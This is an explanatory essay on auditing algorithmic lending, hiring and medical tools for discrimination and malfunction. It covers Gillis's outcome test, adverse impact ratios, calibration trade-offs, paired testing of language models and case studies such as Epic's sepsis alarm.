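Premise 1 covers most of what people fear from a lender, but the law also considers the lender's reasons. In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others without adequate justification. Measured outcomes are most directly relevant to disparate impact.

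An experiment with simulated borrowers supports premise 2. Gillis developed the simulation with the economist Jann Spiess, and in an early version they fitted the same type of model to ten random samples from one population. The ten models used quite different subsets of more than 80 variables, yet their predictions for each racial group were similar. An auditor might have objected to a variable in one model when another model treated the groups in much the same way without it.

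Premise 3 matters because lenders often defend themselves by pointing to the information they left out. After a complaint that a man had received a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, Goldman Sachs replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". That reply would be reassuring only if nothing else in an application revealed the applicant's gender.

Premise 4 describes a real advantage of automation. When mortgage brokers set the final terms of a loan, a regulator can study only the prices that actual borrowers paid, after any harm has happened. With an automated rule, the regulator can generate prices for thousands of invented applicants in an afternoon, then run the same applicants through a rival lender's rule.

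### What the simulated lender shows

Gillis used about 3,000 real mortgage applications made in the Boston area in 1990. The data include around 40 facts about each applicant and loan, such as debts, credit history and race, but not whether the borrower later defaulted. Gillis therefore estimated each applicant's probability of default from lenders' past decisions to approve or reject applications, scaled the estimates to match published default rates, and simulated who defaulted. Gillis then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict default using 2,000 applicants and applied it to another 2,000.

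The model did not receive the applicants' race, but it still predicted higher risks for minority applicants than for white ones. Gillis then removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The gap between the two groups' median predicted risks shrank but did not disappear. It shrank partly because the model had fewer variables to tell applicants apart, which pushed everyone's predictions closer together.

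This experiment shows that removing inputs doesn't guarantee equal results, but not that the model inferred anyone's race. Gillis left race out of the calculation that produced the default probabilities, so the remaining gap could reflect only differences in debts or credit history. Because the defaults are simulated, the size of the gap isn't evidence about real borrowers.

A separate test provides evidence that a model can rebuild forbidden information. Gillis used the other variables to predict whether applicants were married and whether they were older than the local median. The predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90 for marital status and 0.84 for age, compared with 0.50 for guessing. An AUC of 0.90 means that, given a random married applicant and a random unmarried one, the model will rate the married applicant as more likely to be married 90% of the time.

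Gillis also says that the mortgage data predict whether an applicant is Black better than postcode areas do, even though postcodes are commonly assumed to be the obvious proxy for race. But the AUC reported in the article is higher for postcode areas (0.86) than for the mortgage data (0.79), which would mean that postcodes predict better. An auditor should not rely on this comparison until the conflict is resolved.

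Even when a model could infer a protected characteristic from other data, doing so may not improve its predictions. Gillis distinguishes two situations. Race may help predict default only because it correlates with something the lender can't see, such as wealth. Better data on wealth would then make race less useful. But age may affect repayment directly, since an older borrower is more likely to die before paying off the loan. In that case, richer data only make it easier for the model to infer the borrower's age, which the law forbids it to use.

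### When including race narrows the gap

Leaving race out can even widen the gap. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common among white and minority applicants, and able people default less often. The lender cannot observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead. Colleges discriminate against minority students, which makes attendance a poorer guide to their ability. A model that uses attendance alone predicts higher risks for minority applicants, but adding race makes the two groups' predictions more similar.

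For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 white and 1,000 minority applicants. Half of each group are reliable and default 2% of the time, and the other half are risky and default 10%, so the true average default rate is 6% in both groups.

| | White applicants | Minority applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable applicants who attended college | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Risky applicants who attended college | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
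| Average predicted default, race excluded | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Average predicted default, race included | 6.0% | 6.0% |

If the lender doesn't use race, it predicts a 3.6% risk for everyone who attended college and 7.4% for everyone who did not. Three quarters of the minority applicants did not attend, compared with half of the white applicants, so the average predicted risk is higher for minority applicants. If the lender uses race, it can account for the fact that not attending college is a weaker sign of risk for minority applicants. Among people who did not attend, it then predicts 6.8% for minority applicants and 8.4% for white applicants, and the two groups' average predicted risks become equal.

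Gillis does not claim that including race always narrows the gap. If a characteristic is directly related to default, including it will probably not help. Nobody can reliably predict the effect from a list of inputs, which is a reason to measure it. It is doubtful that American law would allow a lender to use race for this purpose, though some scholars think it might.

### The outcome test

Gillis proposes a test with three stages. First, the lender chooses its inputs and algorithm. The regulator then applies the resulting rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers and records the price each would pay. Finally, the regulator decides whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination. Gillis sets no numerical limit because people still disagree about what discrimination law is for. Instead, Gillis suggests two comparisons.

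One comparison is between borrowers who are "similarly situated", meaning alike in the ways that ought to affect the price. The result depends heavily on which ways those are. If the regulator of the invented lender compares people with the same college record, it will find no difference, because the race-blind rule treats them identically. If it compares equally reliable people, it will find an average predicted risk of 4.4% for reliable white applicants and 5.9% for reliable minority ones.

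A regulator cannot avoid this choice by adjusting for every input the lender used. A rule that doesn't use race will always give the same price to two people with identical inputs, so every such rule will pass the comparison. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) similarly criticizes the usual statistical approach because it can at best detect the direct effect of race on decisions, which limits its use for auditing rules that don't use race.

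The other comparison is with a baseline, such as the lender's previous method. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has relied on this kind of comparison. It sent the online lender Upstart a "no-action letter" in 2017, and in 2019 it reported Upstart's own comparison of its model with a hypothetical traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. These averages do not show how each group fared. When the Bureau renewed the letter in 2020, it required Upstart to report how accurate the model was for each group and how it affected access to credit compared with other models.

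Using a baseline avoids holding an algorithm to a stricter standard than the method it replaces. But if the old method was very unfair, a slightly less unfair algorithm will pass. Gillis therefore suggests raising the baseline over time.

The results also depend on the choice of hypothetical borrowers. In their earlier work, Gillis and Spiess applied one rule to simulated applicants from two parts of the Boston area. The predicted risks were similar across racial groups in the more rural part but quite different in the more urban Suffolk County. A regulator that wants to compare lenders should therefore test all their rules on the same hypothetical borrowers. It should also keep the data secret, so that no lender can tune its rule to the test.

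In principle, the test needs only black-box access and a set of borrowers whose race the regulator knows. The lender doesn't need to record race. But the regulator's data must include every input the rule requires, and *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* notes that lending models often use thousands of proprietary variables. If a lender uses shopping histories, for example, the regulator must either obtain realistic ones or ask the lender to run the test under supervision.

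The test measures outputs, so it can show what a borrower would pay but not whether the borrower could afford it.

### The case for checking inputs

Robert Bartlett and three colleagues have proposed an alternative, the input accountability test. As Gillis describes it, the test splits each input into a part that predicts what the lender legitimately wants to know, such as creditworthiness, and a leftover part. If the leftover part correlates with a protected characteristic, the lender may not use the input.

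College attendance would fail this test at the hypothetical lender. Among reliable applicants, 80% of white applicants but only 40% of minority applicants attended college. Attendance therefore differs by race even among people equally likely to repay, so the lender would have to stop using it.

A regulator using Gillis's test might well agree there is a problem, because reliable minority applicants face higher predicted risks than reliable white ones. But it would measure the alternatives before deciding what the lender should do. If the lender drops college attendance and has nothing to replace it with, it must predict a 6% risk for everyone. The gap between the groups disappears, but reliable minority applicants gain nothing, since their average predicted risk rises from 5.9% to 6.0%. Risky applicants benefit most. If the lender makes loans only to people with a predicted risk below 5%,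 the effect is worse, because it would lend to nobody instead of to 500 white and 250 minority applicants.

The regulator might instead find that adding records of rent payments narrows the gap while still identifying reliable borrowers. Gillis makes this point about traditional credit scores, which may overlook rent. Restricting lenders to familiar inputs could keep people without a conventional credit history from getting loans, and minority borrowers are more likely to lack such a history.

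Gillis also doubts that lenders could apply the input accountability test without giving up most of their data. Even traditional inputs might fail it, and then lenders could not adjust prices to individual risk. An earlier proposal by Bartlett and colleagues would have allowed inputs that fit an economic model of how people repay debts, based on factors such as income, wealth and regular expenses. Gillis objects that nobody knows the true model. For instance, research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people may default less when they must repay in public, because they care about their reputation.

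A defender of Bartlett and colleagues could reply that reliable minority applicants should not suffer for discrimination by colleges, even if the lender's alternatives are worse. A lender can also use their test to identify which input is causing concern, which it cannot do from a gap in prices. The test therefore seems more useful for finding a suspicious input than for deciding automatically that the lender must remove it.

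Judging a large set of inputs one at a time has a further weakness, because inputs that are each poor predictors of a protected characteristic may predict it well together. In 2019, the US housing department proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that none of its inputs was a close substitute for such a characteristic. The department dropped this defence from its final rule in 2020. Under such a defence, the simulated lender could have removed the ten variables most correlated with race and still produced a gap.

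### Objections to relying on outcomes

Someone has to choose which outcome to measure. At the invented lender, the auditor could compare average prices, the prices that reliable people pay, or the number of people who get loans, and each could lead to a different verdict. Gillis accepts this but replies that outcome testing brings the choice into the open, where a regulator can debate and change it. A rule about inputs also requires someone to choose which inputs seem relevant to repayment. This is a good reply, as long as the auditor settles the standard before seeing the results, so that the audit does not end in a dispute like the one over COMPAS. The standard itself also needs scrutiny, because a regulator that treats everyone with the same credit score as similarly situated accepts whatever unfairness went into the score.

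Measuring real repayments does not solve the problem either, because a lender has no repayment records for the people it rejected. If it wrongly rejected most minority applicants, its records will contain little evidence of the mistake, and a test on hypothetical borrowers would not supply the missing evidence.

Outcome testing works badly for rare disasters. If the software in an insulin pump gives a fatal dose once in every million uses on average, there is still about a 5% chance that nobody will have died after three million uses, which is too long to wait. An auditor can instead run the software on simulated patients and count warning signs, such as doses just outside the safe range, but this helps only if the simulation includes the conditions that lead to a fatal dose. The auditor should therefore give more weight to the design, for example by checking whether a separate device limits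 the dose regardless of the software's output. Outcome testing works much better for pricing, because every applicant gets a price and a few thousand cases can reveal a pattern.

A good record may also stop being relevant when a developer updates the system. A lender that retrains its model every month could have an excellent record in May and a serious problem in June. An auditor can run the same test cases on every new version, which is much harder to do with a changing staff of loan officers, but these tests update only the evidence about outputs. Evidence about repayment has to be collected again for each version, and borrowers may take years to default. An auditor should therefore give an old record less weight after a large change and ask what the developer altered. The applicants can change too, and Gillis and Spiess's comparison of two parts of Boston suggests that a gap can appear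 even when the rule stays the same.

A system can also produce equal results in an unlawful way. The version of the invented lender that uses race predicts an average risk of 6.0% for each group, so an auditor who checked only the averages would pass it. But it would charge a white applicant without a college education more than a minority applicant with the same record. That may be disparate treatment, even though the purpose of using race is to correct for discrimination by colleges.

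The auditor can often detect such a rule by comparing people who differ only in race, which here would reveal predicted risks of 8.4% and 6.8%. But Gillis calls this comparison a second-best way to find out whether a lender used a protected characteristic, for cases where nobody can answer the question directly. If the auditor can see the list of inputs and race is on it, reading the list is quicker and more certain than inferring the use of race from thousands of prices. A list without race is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because the model may have reconstructed race from other inputs. Prices also can't show what the designers intended.

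The last objection is that outcomes can show something is wrong but seldom why. From the prices alone, a regulator cannot tell whether the invented lender's minority applicants are riskier or the lender is overestimating their risk. Repayment records can help. If the lender predicts that 6.5% of its minority borrowers will default and only 6.0% do, it is overestimating their risk, provided there are enough loans to rule out chance.

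Auditors can learn more by changing one input and running the rule again, as the journalists did when they changed the recorded sex of Rotterdam's welfare recipients. This shows which inputs affect the result, but not how a misleading value got into the training data. A hidden step may also go unnoticed, as one did in New York's DNA program until experts read the code. So outcomes deserve less weight when the auditor has to recommend a repair than when the question is whether a group is worse off.

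### When to restrict the model instead

A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by allowing only models simple enough to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses when this is worthwhile for a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's complex model and whose aims differ somewhat from the lender's. For example, the lender may care only about profit, while the regulator also wants to reduce racial disparities.

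Blattner, Nelson and Spiess conclude that requiring a fully transparent model is wasteful if the regulator's aims and the company's are not too far apart and the best predictions need a complex model. The regulator should instead allow the complex model and audit the specific point on which their interests conflict, such as a racial gap in lending. Explanations of how the model behaves on average are less useful because they may leave out what the regulator is worried about. When the researchers applied this analysis to consumer lending, complex models with targeted audits did better than simple transparent ones for both the lender and the regulator.

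Restricting the lender to a simple model is more attractive when that model predicts almost as well as a complex one, since the regulator then gives up little accuracy for a model it can read. It is also more attractive when the lender has a strong reason to act against the regulator's aims, because a targeted audit covers only the conflict the regulator thought to measure, and the lender may act against those aims in a way the audit doesn't cover.

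An auditor with access to the training data can check part of this directly by training a simple model on the same data and comparing its accuracy and racial gap with those of the lender's model. In Gillis's simulation, a model limited to a few traditional inputs predicted default less accurately than one that used everything except race. If a real lender's simple model did nearly as well as its complex one, the lender would struggle to justify using a model that nobody could interpret.

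## Measuring outcomes for bias

To measure bias, an auditor chooses a decision and the groups to compare, finds out who belongs to each group, and collects a suitable set of cases. The auditor then computes the disparity between the groups and tests whether chance could have produced it. If the disparity is probably real, someone has to ask whether the system's purpose justifies it, and whether another system would serve that purpose with less disparity.

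Much of the vocabulary for measuring bias comes from American employment law, which is changing fast. The arithmetic applies equally well to loans, medical care or a chatbot's answers.

### Choosing the decision and the groups

Hiring usually involves several decisions, and one can hide the effect of another. Suppose a CV-screening tool passes 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. Interviewers then hire a fifth of the men they see and a third of the women. Ten per cent of each group gets a job, so an auditor who compared only the share of each group hired would find no disparity, even though the tool passes women at three fifths of the rate for men.

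The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces American law against discrimination at work. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which EEOC (1978) adopted with three other federal agencies, the agencies usually take no action over one part of a selection process if the overall results are acceptable. This policy covers only enforcement, so an auditor hired to check the screening tool still has to measure the tool itself.

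If the system produces scores, the auditor also needs to know the cut-off, because the disparity can change with it. The standardised mean difference does not depend on a cut-off. It is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and Black and colleagues list it among the measures that lenders' testers use. It can miss a gap that exists only near the cut-off, where the decisions change.

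Checking sex and race separately can miss differences between combinations of the two. For example, a tool might consider 100 people in each of four groups and select 30 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 30 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants, but the tool selects Black men and white women only two thirds as often as white men and Black women. Each combination contains fewer people, however, so differences are more likely to arise by chance.

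### Finding out who belongs to which group

The best source of demographic data is usually what people have reported about themselves. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex and several racial and ethnic groups. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Those figures covered employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate selection rates from them, but investigators used them to decide which employers to look at.

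Many lenders are reluctant to ask customers about race. Black and colleagues report that the industry's standard substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address. It became common after the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a paper on it.

The calculation starts with the racial mix of people with the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose 60% of people with the surname are Black and 40% are white, ignoring other groups. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and four in 10,000 of the country's white residents live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The auditor multiplies 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 4, which gives 0.6 and 1.6. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 0.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 27%. The method assumes that, among people of the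 same race, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

Mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. If a fifth of the people labelled B belong to A, and a tenth of those labelled A belong to B, the measured rates will be 29% and 22%, and the measured ratio will be 0.76. This assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, which may not be true. A Black applicant who lives in a rich, mostly white area is more likely to get a loan, and BISG is more likely to label them white. Mistakes of that kind can exaggerate the gap. An auditor should test the method on people whose race is known and report its error rate.

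### Collecting the cases

An auditor should use every decision from a stated period if they are all available, and otherwise a random sample with enough people from the smallest group. The auditor should also check the pool of applicants. For example, a recent recruitment campaign aimed at women may have attracted women whose qualifications differ from those of the employer's usual applicants, and the 1978 guidelines allow for this.

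Auditors should test a system on cases from the population it will judge. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), trained four types of model to approve mortgages at similar rates for men and women, using data from one part of the Boston area. When they ran the models on data from another part, the gap in approval rates grew for all four. For one type, logistic regression, it went from 8.7 percentage points to 30.6, an increase that an audit using only the first area's data would have missed.

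### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 120 of 400 applicants in group A and 21 of 100 in group B. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio is 0.70. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that luck would typically produce if the tool treated both groups alike:

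z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/100)]

Here p is the overall selection rate, 141 out of 500, or 28.2%. The standard error is about 5 percentage points and the gap is 9, so z is about 1.8. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The tool fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is not statistically significant.

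With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 30% and 28.5%, the opposite happens. The table also gives a 95% interval for each ratio, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| | 400 in A, 100 in B | 10,000 in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rates | 30% and 21% | 30% and 28.5% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.47 to 1.05 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
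| z | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Fewer people selected from B than at A's rate | 9 | 150 |

In the smaller case, the auditor should report that the disparity is large but uncertain. The tool may select people from group B at less than half the rate for group A, or it may not disadvantage them at all. Reporting either that the tool failed or that the auditor found no bias would be misleading. If the tool had selected three more people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The auditor should ask for more data, which under the guidelines can come from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. If the rates stayed the same with twice as many applicants, z would be about 2.5.

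In the larger case, the auditor should report a small disparity that is probably real. With a big enough sample, even a gap that hardly matters can be statistically significant. Here, 150 people missed out on a place because of the gap. Whether that is acceptable depends on what they lost and how easily the developer could have avoided the gap, so the report should give the number of people affected as well as the ratio.

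Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". American courts have used both the four-fifths rule and significance tests, which often give opposite results. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, a federal appeals court declined to require practical significance, so a gap like the one in the larger of the two examples might be enough to start a claim in that court's jurisdiction.

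The ratio also depends on which result the auditor counts. If 99% of group A and 97% of group B pass a fraud check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, yet people in group B fail three times as often. When the harmful result is rare, an auditor should report both ratios.

Auditors who make many comparisons will find some statistically significant gaps by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one z-score beyond ±1.96 is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Auditors should therefore list the planned comparisons before seeing the data and report all of them.

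### The rule's legal status in 2026

EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The US government has since turned against this approach. In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them to consider race when hiring.

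OPM, the government's personnel office, then removed the guidelines from its rules on federal hiring. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the selection standards in the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026).

Employers can still be held liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers not to treat the opinion as permission to stop monitoring their hiring tools. An auditor can still report the ratio, which New York City's bias audit law also uses, but should not present 0.8 as a legal pass mark.

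### Equal error rates and calibration

A selection rate does not show whether the decisions were right. An auditor who knows what happened afterwards can compare error rates. A false alarm is a prediction of trouble that never comes, and a miss is trouble that the system failed to predict. Error rates are equal when each kind of mistake is as common in one group as in another. Calibration, the standard cited by the developer of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

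These standards generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome the tool predicts is more common in one group. Suppose a tool gives each defendant a high or a low score. In both groups, 70% of defendants with high scores and 20% of those with low scores reoffend, so the tool is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with high scores | 600 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
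| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms, among those who do not reoffend | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |
| Misses, among those who reoffend | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |

People in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to have a high score as those in group B. The developer could reduce this difference by giving high scores to some of the people in group B who now have low ones. But a high score would then mean a lower risk in group B than in group A, so the tool would no longer be calibrated.

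The conflict is not peculiar to these numbers. Let p be the base rate, m the miss rate and v the share of high scores that prove correct. The tool correctly gives high scores to a share p(1 − m) of the whole group. For every v correct high scores there are 1 − v false alarms, so false alarms make up p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false alarm rate:

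false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose a tool's high scores are right equally often in two groups, and it misses the same share of actual cases in each. If the groups' base rates differ, their false alarm rates must differ too. The main exception is a tool whose high scores are always right, since it raises no false alarms in either group. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), which used COMPAS as its main example. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a later analysis, using a monitoring tool called AVOIR, that confirmed both sides' claims about COMPAS, each under its own definition of fairness.

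An auditor therefore has to choose a standard, preferably by asking whom the mistakes harm. If a court detains everyone with a high score, false alarms lead it to detain people who would have committed no crime, which is a strong reason to compare false alarm rates. A doctor who reads a score as a patient's probability of illness needs calibrated scores. Whichever standard takes priority, the auditor should publish the base rates and both sets of figures. The auditor should also scrutinize the base rates, since arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol.

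### Comparing success rates among the people accepted

Often, outcomes are known only for the people the system accepted. A popular test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in the 1950s, compares how well those people did across groups. If a lender's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the lender may be demanding more of minority applicants. Economists call this "the outcome test", but it is much narrower than outcome testing as a whole.

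The test can mislead even when a lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying without error and approves anyone whose chance is at least 50%.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 20 | Approve |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | Approve |
| 30% | 20 | 40 | Reject |

The lender approves 80 people in group A, of whom 66 repay, or 82.5%. It approves 60 in group B, of whom 42 repay, or 70%. The lender used the same cut-off for everyone, but group A has more applicants far above it, so the test would wrongly suggest that the lender was tougher on group A.

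This problem is called inframarginality. An auditor can judge the lender's standard from the marginal borrowers, those who only just qualified, but an average also includes everyone who qualified easily. The marginal borrowers here are the ones with a 60% chance of repaying, and they repay equally often in both groups. An auditor who can see the system's scores should therefore compare people just above the cut-off, if there are enough of them.

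An auditor without the scores can use the test in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024). Under this test, the auditor reports discrimination against a group only if it has both a lower approval rate and a higher success rate among those approved. In the example, group A has the higher repayment rate but also the higher approval rate, so the result is inconclusive. Suppose instead that the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment from group B alone, and so approves only 20 people in that group, of whom 18 repay. Group B's approval rate is now 20%, against 80% for group A, and its repayment rate is 90%, against 82.5%. The test now correctly indicates discrimination against group B.

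Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test gives the right answer under one main condition, which is that as the estimated chance of success rises, the share of applicants who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling. The condition held approximately in their data on loans, bail, police searches and law students. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was almost always right when it gave an answer. The success-rate test alone was often wrong, and sometimes indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favoured.

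They also applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. Because a search is unwelcome, the signs of discrimination are reversed, so the test looks for a group that officers search more often but find contraband on less often. It suggested discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. The success-rate test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which is hard to reconcile with other research on policing.

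The combined test can still fail if one group is easier to judge than the other. In one of Gaebler and Goel's hypothetical cases, a lender uses the same 50% cut-off for everyone. It lends to 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and the repayment rates are 67% and 62%. The test wrongly reports discrimination against the first group, whose applicants the lender can tell apart more easily. This is a concern for AI systems because a model may have much richer data on some groups than on others. The test can also miss real discrimination, so an inconclusive result does not rule it out.

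### Paired testing

An auditor who can send inputs to the system can use paired testing, which avoids the difficulty of comparing different people. The auditor submits pairs of inputs that differ in only one detail, such as a name or a pronoun. A consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and told them to pick the better candidate. The jobs came from 70 professions. Rozado presented each pair of CVs twice, with the names swapped, so a better CV could not account for the result. All the models favoured the women, who won about 57% of roughly 30,800 comparisons.

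Other details affected the choice too. Most of the models tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt, so an auditor who always put the men first would have got a different result. Adding "he/him" or "she/her" after a name slightly improved that candidate's chances. When the models scored CVs one at a time, the women's advantage was negligible. An auditor should therefore set the task exactly as the employer does. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so its figures don't show what an employer would see today.

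Paired testing needs fewer cases than a comparison of separate groups, provided the auditor analyses the pairs as pairs. In a hypothetical test of a screening tool with 1,000 pairs of applications, the tool accepts both versions in 300 pairs, rejects both in 660, accepts only the version with a white-sounding name in 28, and accepts only the version with a Black-sounding name in 12. The overall acceptance rates are 32.8% and 31.2%, and an auditor who treated these as two unrelated groups would get a z of about 0.8. Only the 40 pairs with different results help show whether the name affects the result. Comparing 28 with 12 gives z = (28 − 12) ÷ √40, or about 2.5.

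Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should also submit some identical pairs to see how often the results differ by chance. Using many names for each group helps, since a name may also suggest age or social class. Even a perfect set of pairs measures only the effect of the detail that changed, so swapping names would not reveal a penalty for career breaks.

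### The health tool that predicted cost

A system can pass most of these tests if the auditor accepts its developer's definition of success. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the classic case, an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

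The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, including their scores, bills, diagnoses and test results. The algorithm was fair as a predictor of cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

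The researchers estimated that removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who could only test the algorithm on invented patients could not have discovered the problem. Even an auditor with both the scores and the bills would have found the tool well calibrated. The researchers needed independent records of the patients' health to show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

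The developer then worked with the researchers on a replacement. In the developer's national data, a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### Justifications and less discriminatory alternatives

A disparity does not always justify abandoning a system. In a Title VII case, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

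Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer can justify a test with a validity study, for instance by showing that people with higher scores do better at the job. An auditor reviewing such a study should check how the employer measured performance, because the health algorithm would have passed a validity study based on cost.

The Office of Legal Counsel now wants a much easier standard for employers, under which a practice needs only a rational link to a valid business purpose and an alternative counts only if it is equally effective. The guidelines instead call for the less harmful of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid". Suppose an alternative hiring tool would raise the adverse impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.90 but cut the share of correct predictions from 80% to 79%. An employer who followed the guidelines might have to adopt it, while one who followed the Office's opinion could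 probably refuse. The auditor's job is to report how the change would affect both the ratio and accuracy, so that others can apply the law.

An auditor with access to the training data can search for fairer alternatives to the model. The simplest method is to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and measure the disparity again. Black and colleagues found that most lenders in their interviews relied on this method, though a few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed almost as well as the best. Several practitioners thought that removing single inputs no longer worked for complex models.

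A larger search is more likely to find a good alternative, but also more likely to find one that only looks good by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall call this "d-hacking". They randomly split the Boston mortgage data into training and test sets ten times. Logistic regression had the largest average gap between men's and women's approval rates, at about 20 percentage points, while the other three types of model averaged between 9 and 11. On one split, however, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who reported only that split could have presented the type of model with the largest average gap as the fairest.

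Black, Gillis and Hall want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. An auditor can also hold back some cases the developer has never seen and measure the chosen model on them once. If the improvement in fairness disappears, the developer's search probably found a model that looked fairer only because of how the data happened to be split.

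## Measuring outcomes for malfunction

To test whether a system malfunctions, an auditor writes down what counts as a failure, chooses cases that resemble real use and, before release, measures how often the system fails on them. Someone has to keep measuring failures after release, because the cases, the users and the system will change.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, and it damages the organs. Patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 the American software company Epic Systems released a sepsis alarm that gives every hospital patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

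*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked Epic's sepsis alarm against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The alarm's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.50 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The alarm went off in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It was even less useful as a supplement to doctors' judgement, because it identified just 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly.

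Epic and the researchers defined success differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to official ones and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and that clinicians sometimes miss it.

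Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the original alarm, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUC of 0.65.

### Later tests of the alarm

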